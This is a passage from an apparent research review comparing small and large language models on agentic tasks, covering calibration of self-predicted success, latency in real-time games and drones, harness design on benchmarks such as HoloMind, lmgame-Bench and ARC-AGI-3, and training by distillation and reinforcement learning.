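Suvarna and colleagues also asked each model, before it took any action, how likely it was to complete the task. On TBLite, the average prediction exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the differences were 15, 24 and 41 points.

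Much of this difference comes from the success rates. The average predictions on TBLite work out at roughly 86% for GLM-5.2 and 77% and 80% for the small models, so the small models were only slightly less confident but succeeded much less often. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The Brier score for such predictions is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. The small models did worse than if they had always answered "50%", which would score 0.25.

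Larger models can be badly overconfident too. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-122B, halfway through web research tasks, estimated a 77% chance of success on average but succeeded in 31% of them. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted 77% success and achieved 22%.

### When a failed attempt can't be undone

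The terminal results come from command-line work with one frontier model, so they may not hold for games or robots. Repeated attempts, in particular, should help less there. Each terminal attempt started on a fresh computer, but a robot that drops and breaks a glass can't try again with the same glass. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that robot trials also take physical time, and that a single wrong action can ruin the task or damage the hardware. A single wrong action can also end some games. In the text game ScienceWorld, an example given in *PACE* (2026), using the "focus" command on the wrong object ends the episode immediately with a score of −100.

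Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, ruins the task permanently with probability q, and otherwise leaves everything as it was. If the model stops when it succeeds, its chance of success within k attempts is

P = p / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ᵏ)

If a small model has p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, and a frontier model has p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the gap on the first attempt is 30 points. With ten fresh starts, the small model would succeed 97% of the time and the frontier model almost always, leaving a gap of 3 points. Without fresh starts, their chances would be 60% and 86%, a gap of 26 points. More attempts would barely help the small model, because its chance of success can't exceed 60%.

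Even harmless failures can spoil later attempts through self-conditioning if they stay in the prompt. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) found that pass@3 on software tasks was 81.2%, compared with the 98.6% predicted by treating retries as independent. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After a command failed, the probability that a model would choose it again from four candidates rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the effect came from having the failed command in the prompt, whatever the error message said. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model.

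The model can instead consider several actions and carry out only the one judged best. This avoids the need for failed attempts but again depends on good judgement. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model controlled a simulated household robot. Adding a fine-tuned checker raised its success rate from 65% to 71% on one benchmark and from 44% to 51% on another, while an untrained checker gave no meaningful gain.

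### The same failures more often, or a missing ability

Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-5 sort failed attempts at terminal tasks into categories. Repeating steps, disobeying instructions and checking work poorly were among the most common problems for all three models. Each was more common in the small models' failures than in GLM-5.2's. The researchers conclude that small models fail in broadly the same ways as frontier models, but more often.

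The other terminal results mostly fit this reading. The small models solved most TBLite tasks at least once and chose among attempts better than chance. But the categories describe behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes, as with the empty drawer.

The multi-robot missions are the best evidence that a small model can lack a distinct ability. Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B was nearly as good as GPT-6.1 Sol with one robot but completed only 4 of the 35 missions with several. Making more mistakes in general would not easily produce such a sharp difference. However, the 4 successes suggest that the ability was not entirely missing, and the model's training may have taught coordination badly. Scout shows that a small model can learn to judge success very well, at least on familiar kinds of task, so a released model's weakness is not necessarily due to its size.

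Small models therefore seem weaker in all these abilities, but by very different amounts, and a task that depends heavily on their weakest ability can look impossible for them. Repeated attempts at the multi-robot missions would help show whether this is happening there. If the small model's pass@k rose steadily, unreliability would be the better explanation, but if it stayed near 11% after dozens of fresh starts, the model would probably be missing something the missions require.

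## Speed, and when a smaller model does better

A model can also make the right decision too late. In the drone study, the fastest reply took 0.6 seconds and the slowest took 3.5 seconds, and a drone outdoors had to get within 5 metres of its target. Suppose the target moves at 2 metres per second. Between the camera taking a picture and the model replying, the target would move 1.2 metres with the fastest reply and 7 metres with the slowest. A drone that flew exactly to the target's old position would be close enough in the first case and too far away in the second.

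A model can reduce the error by aiming ahead. If the target keeps a steady course, the model with the 3.5-second delay should aim 7 metres in front of it. This requires at least two observations to estimate the target's speed, and a good estimate of the model's own delay. If the target turns round just after the last picture, aiming ahead increases the error to 14 metres.

### What a late answer costs

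In many applications, software keeps applying a model's last answer until a new one arrives. In *StreamDecisionBench*, Lin and Wang (2026) measure in-force accuracy, the share of time during which the answer being applied is correct. They contrast it with untimed accuracy, the share of answers that were correct for the situation the model was shown.

Suppose the correct decision changes every T seconds and the model's new answer takes effect L seconds after each change. The old answer is then out of date for L out of every T seconds. If the model's untimed accuracy is a, and L is shorter than T, then approximately

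in-force accuracy = a × (1 − L/T)

The table applies this to two imaginary models. The fast one replies in 0.6 seconds and has an untimed accuracy of 70%. The slow one replies in 3.5 seconds and has an untimed accuracy of 95%.

| The correct decision changes every | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| (game paused for each reply) | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| 20 seconds | 67.9% | 78.4% |
| 10 seconds | 65.8% | 61.8% |
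| 5 seconds | 61.6% | 28.5% |

The two models are equally good when the correct decision changes about every 11.6 seconds. In general, the crossover is at

T = (a₁L₁ − a₂L₂) / (a₁ − a₂)

where model 1 is the slower and more accurate one. The formula is generous to slow models because it assumes that the model starts on the new situation as soon as it arises. A model that handles one observation at a time has to finish its current answer first, which makes the average wait about 1.5 times L.

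Lin and Wang tested models on eight simulated streams of events. In one, the model decides when to pause a call recorder as a customer reads out card details. In another, it chooses the next instruction for a worker at an assembly station. The in-force scores below are averages over streams in which new information arrives every 0.5 to 8 seconds. Astra, Terra and Luna are OpenAI models. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, replies in 0.23 seconds.

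| Model | Reasoning | Untimed accuracy | In-force accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | low | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| Terra | low | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| Luna | low | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| Terra | off | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| Jev | – | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| Luna | off | 43.5% | 30.9% |

Astra almost never made a mistake, but its answers were out of date about half the time. Jev was wrong far more often but still had the best overall score of the six. But on the two software-debugging streams, Jev scored 38.8%, behind every OpenAI setting except Luna with reasoning off.

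The two rows for Terra show the effect of speed within one model. Switching off its reasoning lowered its untimed accuracy by 14 points but raised its in-force accuracy by 3 points, although a difference that small over three runs could be chance. The same change lowered Luna's accuracy too much for the extra speed to make up for it.

A fast model can also answer at once, with a slow model correcting it later. The best such pair, Perplexity Decider corrected by Astra, reached 69.5%.

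In these streams, the model's answers don't affect the next event. In a game or a flight, a late decision can also put the model in a worse position, so delay may do more harm than the formula implies.

### What a pause removes

Pausing the game while the model thinks sets L to zero, so the score depends only on the quality of the decisions. This matches the real task in a turn-based game, but flying a drone or playing a fighting game also requires speed, which the score then leaves out. SnakeBench and GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal both had such pauses, so neither measures how well a model would play in real time.

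Pausing the game while the model thinks also changes which improvements are worth making. A developer can raise the score by letting the model think for a minute per move, but the same change would ruin its play in real time.

A compromise is to slow the game down. Only the ratio of L to T matters in the formula, so running a game at half speed has the same effect as halving the model's delay. Researchers could therefore run one game at several speeds and find the speed below which a slower model outperforms a faster one.

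GPT-6.2 Astra led overall on KradleBench, a November 2026 benchmark, but a human expert led in real-time combat. The model's response delay is a plausible reason, although combat also requires precise aim and movement, which a model might lack even if the game paused while it chose each action.

### Changing size and speed separately

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how model size affects performance under time pressure. The study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and also varied how many bits stored each number in the model. Using 8 bits instead of 16 makes a model faster with little loss of quality. Using 4 is faster still but often lowers quality a lot, so the study also tried using 4 bits only in the parts of the model where it did the least harm.

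The models played the fighting game Street Fighter in real time. The researchers ran 40 matches between each pair and calculated Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. The table shows the six best versions.

| Parameters | Average bits | Seconds per reply | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8 | 0.195 | 5.99 |
| 7 billion | 7.2 | 0.354 | 2.33 |
| 3 billion | 8 | 0.222 | 2.19 |
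| 3 billion | 16 | 0.349 | 0.25 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 0.394 | −0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 8 | 0.142 | −1.25 |

The 3-billion-parameter model won, and no version of the 14-billion one made the top six. But extra parameters seem to have helped at a given speed. Two versions reply in about 0.35 seconds, and the one with 7 billion parameters has the higher rating. The 3-billion-parameter model came first because it could reply in just over half that time.

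The 1.5-billion-parameter model was the fastest, but its speed did not make up for its poor decisions. Speed also has limited value in the game because each action takes about 0.2 seconds to play out, and a model that replies sooner has to wait.

The same trade-off appears when a single model is compressed. The 3-billion-parameter model at 8 bits won 72.5% of its matches against the 16-bit version. With 30% of its layers reduced to 4 bits it won 80%, and with 60% it won 12.5%. The first two results are 29 and 32 wins out of 40, a difference that could easily be luck, unlike the drop to 12.5%. Kang and colleagues report only the best mixture for each model, which makes the mixed versions look better, and they added worked examples to the prompt to help models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

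The largest model did best in the researchers' other test, a simulation of high-frequency trading in Nvidia and Amazon shares, where models that replied sooner got better prices. The 14-billion-parameter model made 17.2% in a day when it took 1.3 seconds per reply, and 23.1% when 8-bit storage cut that to 0.8 seconds. The 7-billion-parameter model replied faster but made bad decisions and lost money. When the researchers sped it up from 0.62 to 0.39 seconds per reply, its loss grew from 3.3% to 12.9%. The data cover only two shares on one day, so the exact returns mean little.

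A smaller model does better in a real-time task if its speed helps more than its lower accuracy hurts, which depends on how fast the situation changes and how hard the decisions are. These results don't show that small models are better at real-time tasks in general.

### A tiny model that plays DOOM

*Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt, 2026) reports a more extreme result from the 1993 shooting game DOOM. Its 1.3-million-parameter model made 178 kills in ten episodes, while four language models made 13 in total over 28 episodes. The largest language model in the comparison had about 92,000 times as many parameters.

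| Model | Episodes | Frags | Average decisions survived (of 525) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, 1.3 million parameters | 10 | 178 | 388 | 0.031 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 10 | 8 | 81 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-120B | 5 | 3 | 88 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 2 | 87 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 0 | 104 | 0.65 |

The specialist takes in one frame of the game and, instead of writing text, outputs a probability for each of four actions: shoot, move forward, turn left and turn right. One of the researchers played for about two hours to produce its training data, roughly 31,000 frames labelled with the keys pressed. All of that play was in the test scenario, "Defend the Center", in which monsters approach the player from every side of a round arena.

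Further testing supports the specialist's score. The developer of a later model, *tiny-doom-defender*, ran the specialist for 1,000 episodes, and it averaged 20.4 kills. *Training a Tiny Doom Defender* explains that the maximum is 26, because the player has 26 rounds and each can kill one monster.

The language models' scores are harder to interpret. None of the four was a frontier model when the study came out in April 2026. Their prompt described the display and listed the actions but included no instruction to kill monsters, and GPT-4o-mini spent most of its time turning on the spot. They also had no record of earlier frames, although the specialist also played without one.

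The display format suited the specialist. Every model received the scene as a grid of 40 by 25 characters, with brighter characters for brighter areas, plus a measure of distance for each position. The specialist processes the grid one character at a time. Language models usually merge runs of repeated characters into single units, which makes it harder to tell which characters are above or beside each other. All four language models can also read images, but Golchinfar and colleagues did not give them any.

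The study's figures suggest that slow replies don't explain the language models' results, though the researchers partly blame them, arguing that a monster could cross the arena before Nemotron answered. An episode lasts at most 60 seconds of game time, yet Qwen averaged 87 decisions per episode at 13.3 seconds each, or about 19 minutes, so the game must have waited for it. Had the game kept running, Qwen would have had time for about four decisions in a full episode. The study is therefore better evidence about how well the models read this display and choose actions from it than about speed.

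A second test, meant to be fairer to slow models, held each action for 0.57 seconds instead of 0.11. The specialist's total fell from 178 frags to 10, while Gemini Flash Lite made 5. With so few frags, the specialist's lead could be chance (p ≈ 0.3 if each frag is independent). The specialist seems to need frequent small corrections, since holding every action five times as long makes it easy to turn past a monster. It had also learned from play recorded at the faster pace, which may have contributed to the drop.

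The specialist differs from the language models in training, input and output as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller language model would play DOOM better than a larger one. The specialist can also only choose among four actions in a game like this one. Testing the effect of size would require training small and large models on the same frames. Even among specialists, ranking by performance doesn't match ranking by size. *tiny-doom-defender* averages 23.1 kills with only 1.1 million parameters, but its developer changed both the design and the training.

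### A specialist with time to think

Specialists can also win when moves have no time limit. Slay the Spire is a turn-based card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower. *Amber Eye* (2026), by a developer who goes by 8e9f, describes an engine that won 90 of 100 games at the highest difficulty with one of the game's characters. With a sample of 100 games, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier language models win up to 20% of games at the highest difficulty.

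The engine is modeled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The engine started with almost no knowledge of its game and learned from the outcomes of its own play. It played 13.8 million games in about a month on a desktop computer, or roughly five per second. No person could demonstrate that many games, and a general-purpose language model would be far too slow and expensive to play them.

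Before each move, the engine examines up to 262,000 possible positions, allowing for the different cards that could be dealt next. A whole game takes 30 to 60 minutes. A model that took one second to judge each position would need three days to examine that many for a single move. Speed can therefore help even in a game that waits for each move, because a fast model can consider many more possibilities in the same time.

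This kind of training needs a simulator that runs very quickly and gives a clear result at the end of each game. A programmer can build one for Slay the Spire because the game has fixed rules. A robot in a kitchen can't practise 13.8 million times in a month, and a simulation of the kitchen may leave out something important.

### The model that flew lower

Sometimes a cheap model does better for reasons that have little to do with speed. In *SnapBench* (2026), the developer kxzk had seven language models fly a simulated drone over a landscape made of blocks to find three animals and identify each at close range. Only Gemini 3 Flash, the cheapest model in the test, identified any. It usually found one, and in one run it found two that happened to be near each other.

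The animals stood on the ground, so the drone had to descend, which Gemini Flash did. GPT-5.2 got close horizontally but stayed too high, and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to identify animals more than 160 times without approaching at the right angle. Gemini 3 Pro, the more capable model in the same family as Flash, also found nothing.

Each run ended after 50 turns, regardless of how long they took, so Flash's quick replies didn't give it extra attempts. kxzk says this is not a rigorous benchmark. All the models had the same prompt, starting worlds and turn limit, but the developer expects adjusting the prompt for each model to improve the results. Adding one sentence about altitude to the prompt might have changed the ranking.

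The developer offers some guesses about the cause. Flash may have had more training on physical tasks, spatial reasoning may not improve with size, or smaller models may follow instructions more literally. The drone study counts against the last guess, since its smallest models were the worst at following standing instructions, but the other two remain open.

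## How harnesses and training change the gap

Adding a sentence about altitude to SnapBench's prompt would be about the smallest possible change to a harness. With larger changes, the harness can do whole parts of the task for the model.

| Part of the harness | What it does | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| State in text | Reads positions from the game's own data | Interpret a picture |
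| Memory | Stores earlier observations and returns the relevant ones | Keep its own record of what it has seen |
| Planner | Splits the task into ordered subgoals | Hold the whole task in view at every step |
| Skill library | Turns "go to the sink" into many small movements | Steer |
| Checker | Compares the result of an action with the intended result | Notice its own mistakes while acting |
| Retries | Restarts from a saved state after a failure | Succeed the first time |

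Some of these parts work equally well for every model. For example, software that reads positions from the game's data gives the correct positions whichever model is playing. But a planner or checker is often the same language model with a different prompt, so if the model is weak, its planner or checker is weak too. Such a harness can help a model use abilities it already has but can't give it new ones.

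A harness that does part of a task perfectly can widen or narrow the gap. Suppose a model has to read the board correctly and then plan correctly. A small model reads correctly 10% of the time and plans correctly 20% of the time, so it succeeds 2% of the time. A large model's rates are 30% and 80%, so it succeeds 24% of the time. If the harness reads the board for them, their success rates rise to 20% and 80%, and the gap grows from 22 percentage points to 60. On another task, the small model's rates might be 30% and 80% and the large model's 90% and 90%. The same help would then shrink the gap from 57 points to 10, because the models differed mainly in reading.

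### Household chores with HoloMind

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) tested two sizes of one model, each with and without an elaborate harness. Its benchmark, LongAct, has 300 episodes in simulated homes with several rooms. In one, the robot must set up a study by putting a laptop and a mug of pens on the desk, bringing a cup of coffee and turning on the lamp. Episodes have nine goals on average. People typically need more than 500 steps to finish an episode, and language models often take more than 2,000. The simulator supplies distances and outlines the objects in view, so the model doesn't have to work these out from a picture.

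The harness, HoloMind, calls the same language model in several roles. A high-level planner splits the instruction into goals and identifies which depend on others. A low-level planner breaks each goal into smaller ones, such as finding a mug. An executor then chooses functions from a library of navigation and handling skills. One memory holds a map of the objects the robot has seen, and another records what the robot has done and learned, for example that it can hold only one thing at a time.

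A critic monitors the planners and the executor. At each step, it lets the robot continue, requests a small correction or sends the problem back for replanning. When the robot failed to slice some bread, the critic detected that the bread wasn't resting on a surface and recommended putting it down first.

| Model | Harness | Goals completed | Whole tasks completed | Object interactions per episode |
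|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 0.74% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | none | 6.14% | 0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | HoloMind | 7.16% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HoloMind | 24.5% | 3% | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | HoloMind | 51.2% | 15% | 28.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | HoloMind | 38.4% | 9% | 21.5 |
| GPT-5 | HoloMind | 59.0% | 16% | 25.3 |
| Human tester | – | 92.9% | 66.7% | 56.5 |

"Goals completed" is the share of objects that end up in the right place and condition. Both Qwen models did far better with HoloMind, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent's structure, not only the model's size, is decisive on long tasks.

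The last column suggests that part of the improvement came simply from getting the model to interact with objects. Without the harness, the 8-billion-parameter model took about 2,600 navigation steps per episode but interacted with an object only about once every four episodes. A model that almost never touches anything will fail at housework however well it can plan. HoloMind's skill library gives the model ready-made functions for moving around and handling objects. HoloMind was not tested without this library, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from planning and memory.

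The 2-billion-parameter model did poorly even with the harness, completing about as many goals as the 32-billion one did without it. This fits the idea that a harness made of model calls needs a model that can do each job reasonably well. But neither the 2-billion model nor GPT-5 was tested without HoloMind, so the study doesn't show how the harness affects the gap between them.

Zhu and colleagues also removed three parts, one at a time, from the 32-billion-parameter version:

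- Without the critic, the share of goals completed fell from 51.2% to 29.2%, and object interactions rose from 29 to 222 per episode, probably because the robot kept repeating actions that didn't work.
- Without the high-level planner, it fell to 32.6%.
- Without the memory of past actions and lessons, it stayed at 51.3%, but the robot took about 30% more navigation steps.

Without the critic, a 32-billion-parameter model did only slightly better than an 8-billion-parameter model with the full harness, so the critic helped almost as much as the extra parameters. Its effect on whole tasks is less certain because few attempts succeeded. Removing it lowered the success rate from 15.0% to 6.5%, or from 16 successes to 7 if the test used 107 episodes, as the percentages suggest. The researchers did not test the 8-billion-parameter model without the critic, so a smaller model might depend on it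 more or less than the larger one does.

Another test used the 8-billion-parameter model in every role, then replaced it with the 32-billion-parameter model in one role at a time. Upgrading the low-level planner raised the share of goals completed from 24.5% to 42.8%, more than two thirds of the way to the score with the larger model in every role. Upgrading the critic added 4.0 points, the executor 2.6 and the high-level planner 1.8. Most of the gap between the two models therefore came from low-level planning, which turns a goal into steps the robot can carry out. A developer could use the larger model only for that role and the smaller one for the rest.

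### Ratio, difference and log-odds

Whether HoloMind narrowed the gap between the two Qwen models depends on how one measures it. In the Rasch formula, the difference in ability between two models is the difference between their log-odds, where a score p has log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)).

| | 8 billion | 32 billion | Ratio | Difference | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.74% | 6.14% | 8.3 | 5.4 points | 2.2 |
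| With HoloMind | 24.5% | 51.2% | 2.1 | 26.7 points | 1.2 |

The researchers' claim that HoloMind reduces reliance on model scale is based on the ratio, by which the gap shrank to a quarter of its size. In percentage points, the gap became five times as wide, while in log-odds it roughly halved.

If failures do no harm, the ratio of success rates is the right scale for comparing the cost of each success. Suppose the smaller model costs a quarter as much per episode. Without the harness, each completed goal would cost about twice as much with the smaller model as with the larger one. With HoloMind, it would cost about half as much. But the gap grew when measured by the ratio of failure rates, since the smaller model failed 1.06 times as often as the larger one without the harness and 1.55 times as often with it.

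The difference in percentage points is the best measure for deciding whether to use a better model when each task comes up only once. Out of 100 household goals, the larger model would complete about 5 more than the smaller one without the HoloMind harness and 27 more with it. The larger model is therefore a more useful upgrade for someone who already has HoloMind.

Log-odds are suited to comparing how much the harness helped each model, because they account for scores bunching together near 0% and 100%. HoloMind raised the smaller model's log-odds by 3.8. The same increase would have taken the larger model from 6.14% to 74%, but it reached only 51.2%, so the smaller model benefited more on this scale.

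That conclusion depends on the Rasch formula being roughly right and on a very low starting score. With about nine goals in each of 300 episodes, 0.74% is about 20 completed goals at most. A few more or fewer would change the ratio and the log-odds a lot but barely change the difference in points. The success rate for whole tasks can't be used to check the conclusion, because both models scored zero without the harness, which makes their ratio and log-odds undefined.

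### Classic games with a text description and a memory

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six video games, with and without a harness. The harness has two main parts, perception and memory. In puzzle games such as Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the perception part gives the model a table of where everything is. The memory part shows the model recent states and moves, along with written lessons from earlier mistakes.

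Without the harness, 40% of the runs by models that can read images did no better than random play. With it, 87% of all runs beat random play. The table shows four of the models in three games. The models are now old, and none of the four is small, but they differed greatly in ability.

| Model | Sokoban: without | with | 2048: without | with | Candy Crush: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
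| o3 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 128.2 | 128.0 | 106 | 647 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 2.3 | 114.2 | 113.3 | 126 | 484 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 70.4 | 106.7 | 59 | 147 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44.6 | 106.0 | 32 | 129 |
| Random play | 0 | | 100.4 | | 117 | |

The harness widened the gaps in Sokoban and Candy Crush. Nearly every model had scored at the minimum without it, and adding it let the stronger ones use abilities that poor reading of the screen had hidden. Most of o3's scores come from a single run, so the exact size of its gains is uncertain.

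In 2048, where the player slides and merges numbered tiles, the harness narrowed the gap between o3 and Llama from 84 points to 22. But it only raised Llama's play from much worse than random to about the random level.

Testing the two parts separately shows that they help with different problems. In Sokoban, the table of positions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 1.0 to 6.0, while memory alone made no difference. In 2048, memory alone raised Llama's score from 44.6 to 98.1, and the table alone raised it to 73.7. GPT-4o, Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero in Sokoban with either part or both, so reading the board and remembering their moves weren't their only difficulties there.

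The harness also gives weaker models help from a stronger one, o3. It writes the lessons for every model, and in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney it also turns the screen into text. Scores with the harness therefore partly reflect o3's abilities, and a small model running offline on a laptop would not have this help.

### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

With frontier models, changing what the harness keeps between turns can matter as much as upgrading to a new generation of model. ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games don't explain their rules, so a player has to work them out by trying things. The games are scored against the number of actions people take.

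ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its unpublished "semi-private" games using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model writes its own notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long, which is called compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
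|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. The adapter also cut the cost of the maximum-effort run from about $26,000 to $17,000, partly because the model no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly.

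OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, but kept its earlier moves and short notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With its reasoning kept and its history condensed, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games instead of 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

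Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still far above Sol's score, so the adapter explains only part of Astra's success.

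The scores of cheaper models need the same caution. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier tests, are fixed puzzles that a model answers without taking any actions. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists these scores:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
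| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are almost level on the fixed puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. The gap on the games may come from the harnesses rather than from the smaller model being unable to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. The page doesn't list which harness each model used, and GPT-5.6 also scored below 10% before OpenAI changed the settings. Running both models with both harnesses would give a more useful comparison. The "Small" in Inkling's name doesn't establish that it would run on a laptop.

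### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize prefers a common, minimal harness because a specialised one can contain its programmer's solution to the game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The higher score evidently depended on knowledge people had built into the harness. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general AI should be able to manage with simple notes, which can hold everything it needs to solve the games.

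OpenAI argues that a model should be tested with the settings it was trained with and that its users get. The same harness can disadvantage one model more than another. Sol had learned to work with access to its earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning tested it under unfamiliar conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's already had.

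François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, while harnesses designed for the benchmark remain off limits. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but considers this tolerable if the settings and costs are public. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, labeled separately.

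The line between general tools and specialised ones is not always clear. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with ordinary tools for searching files and running programs, compared with 30.2% in ARC Prize's test. The tools contain no knowledge of the games, but they let the model store the whole history in a file and write programs to analyse it.

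The "best harness for each model" rule has another problem for small models, because somebody has to find that harness. OpenAI and Anthropic have employees and money for this, while a small open model may depend on volunteers. Adding more software doesn't necessarily help. Orak's open models gained little from added reflection and planning. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, the winning team told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools hurt its 27-billion-parameter model, which did better when it could improvise. The third-placed entry had software that generated several possible actions and chose among them, but its best run had that software switched off.

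The choice of harness should depend on the question. Someone deciding which model to put on a robot should give each one the best harness available within the same budget and time limit. Researchers measuring the effect of size should run every size in the same harness, then repeat the comparison in at least one other. If the larger model's advantage in log-odds stays about the same, it probably doesn't come from the harness. If it changes a lot, as it did with HoloMind, there is no single gap to report.

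### Learning from a larger model

Training can put some of the help inside the model. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In a game, the teacher might play thousands of episodes. Researchers would keep the successful ones and train the student to give the same replies to the same prompts.

The student can learn more from the teacher's probabilities than from its final choices. Suppose the teacher gives "left" a 55% chance, "up" 44% and "down" 1%. A record of its choice contains only "left", but the probabilities also show that "up" is nearly as good and "down" is a mistake. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for each possible output x and q(x) is the student's, training can reduce

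D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

which is zero when the two match exactly. Companies generally don't release the full probabilities of their closed models, so students of those models usually have to learn from text alone.

The teacher doesn't have to be a language model. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B learned from a program, and the drone model learned from a geometric rule. This avoids copying a larger model's mistakes, but someone has to know the right action in advance. In a kitchen full of unfamiliar objects, a larger model may be the only practical source of examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest using HoloMind to supervise lighter models, but did not test it. This might let a student learn what the teacher could do only with the harness.

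Successful examples contain few mistakes, so they teach a student little about how to recover from them. Suppose the student makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and each mistake puts it in a situation that the teacher never encountered. If it can't recover, it will spend an average of about 37 of the next 100 steps in unfamiliar situations. One remedy is to let the student play and have the teacher correct it in whatever situations it reaches. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model plays on its own and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

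*lmgame-Bench* trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, on a small version of either Sokoban or Tetris, then tested it on both games and several other tasks. The other tasks included Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle; WebShop, a simulated online shop; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and BIRD, a test of writing database queries. All scores are percentages.

| Test | As released | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
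|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two types of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, 2D | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban improved the model's performance on Blocksworld and even on shopping, so it learned more than the moves for one board. Some of the improvement may come from general practice at acting over several turns in the required format. The gain was smaller on the larger Sokoban board, at 3 points instead of 13. Low scores exaggerate the difference in points, but the gain in log-odds was still only half as large (0.46 against 0.92).

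The model got worse at writing database queries after either kind of training, while its mathematics hardly changed. The researchers describe this as a failure to transfer, but the training may have harmed the model's performance on BIRD. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters the model uses for everything else, so improving one skill can damage another. A common precaution is to mix general examples into the training data, as the drone researchers did.

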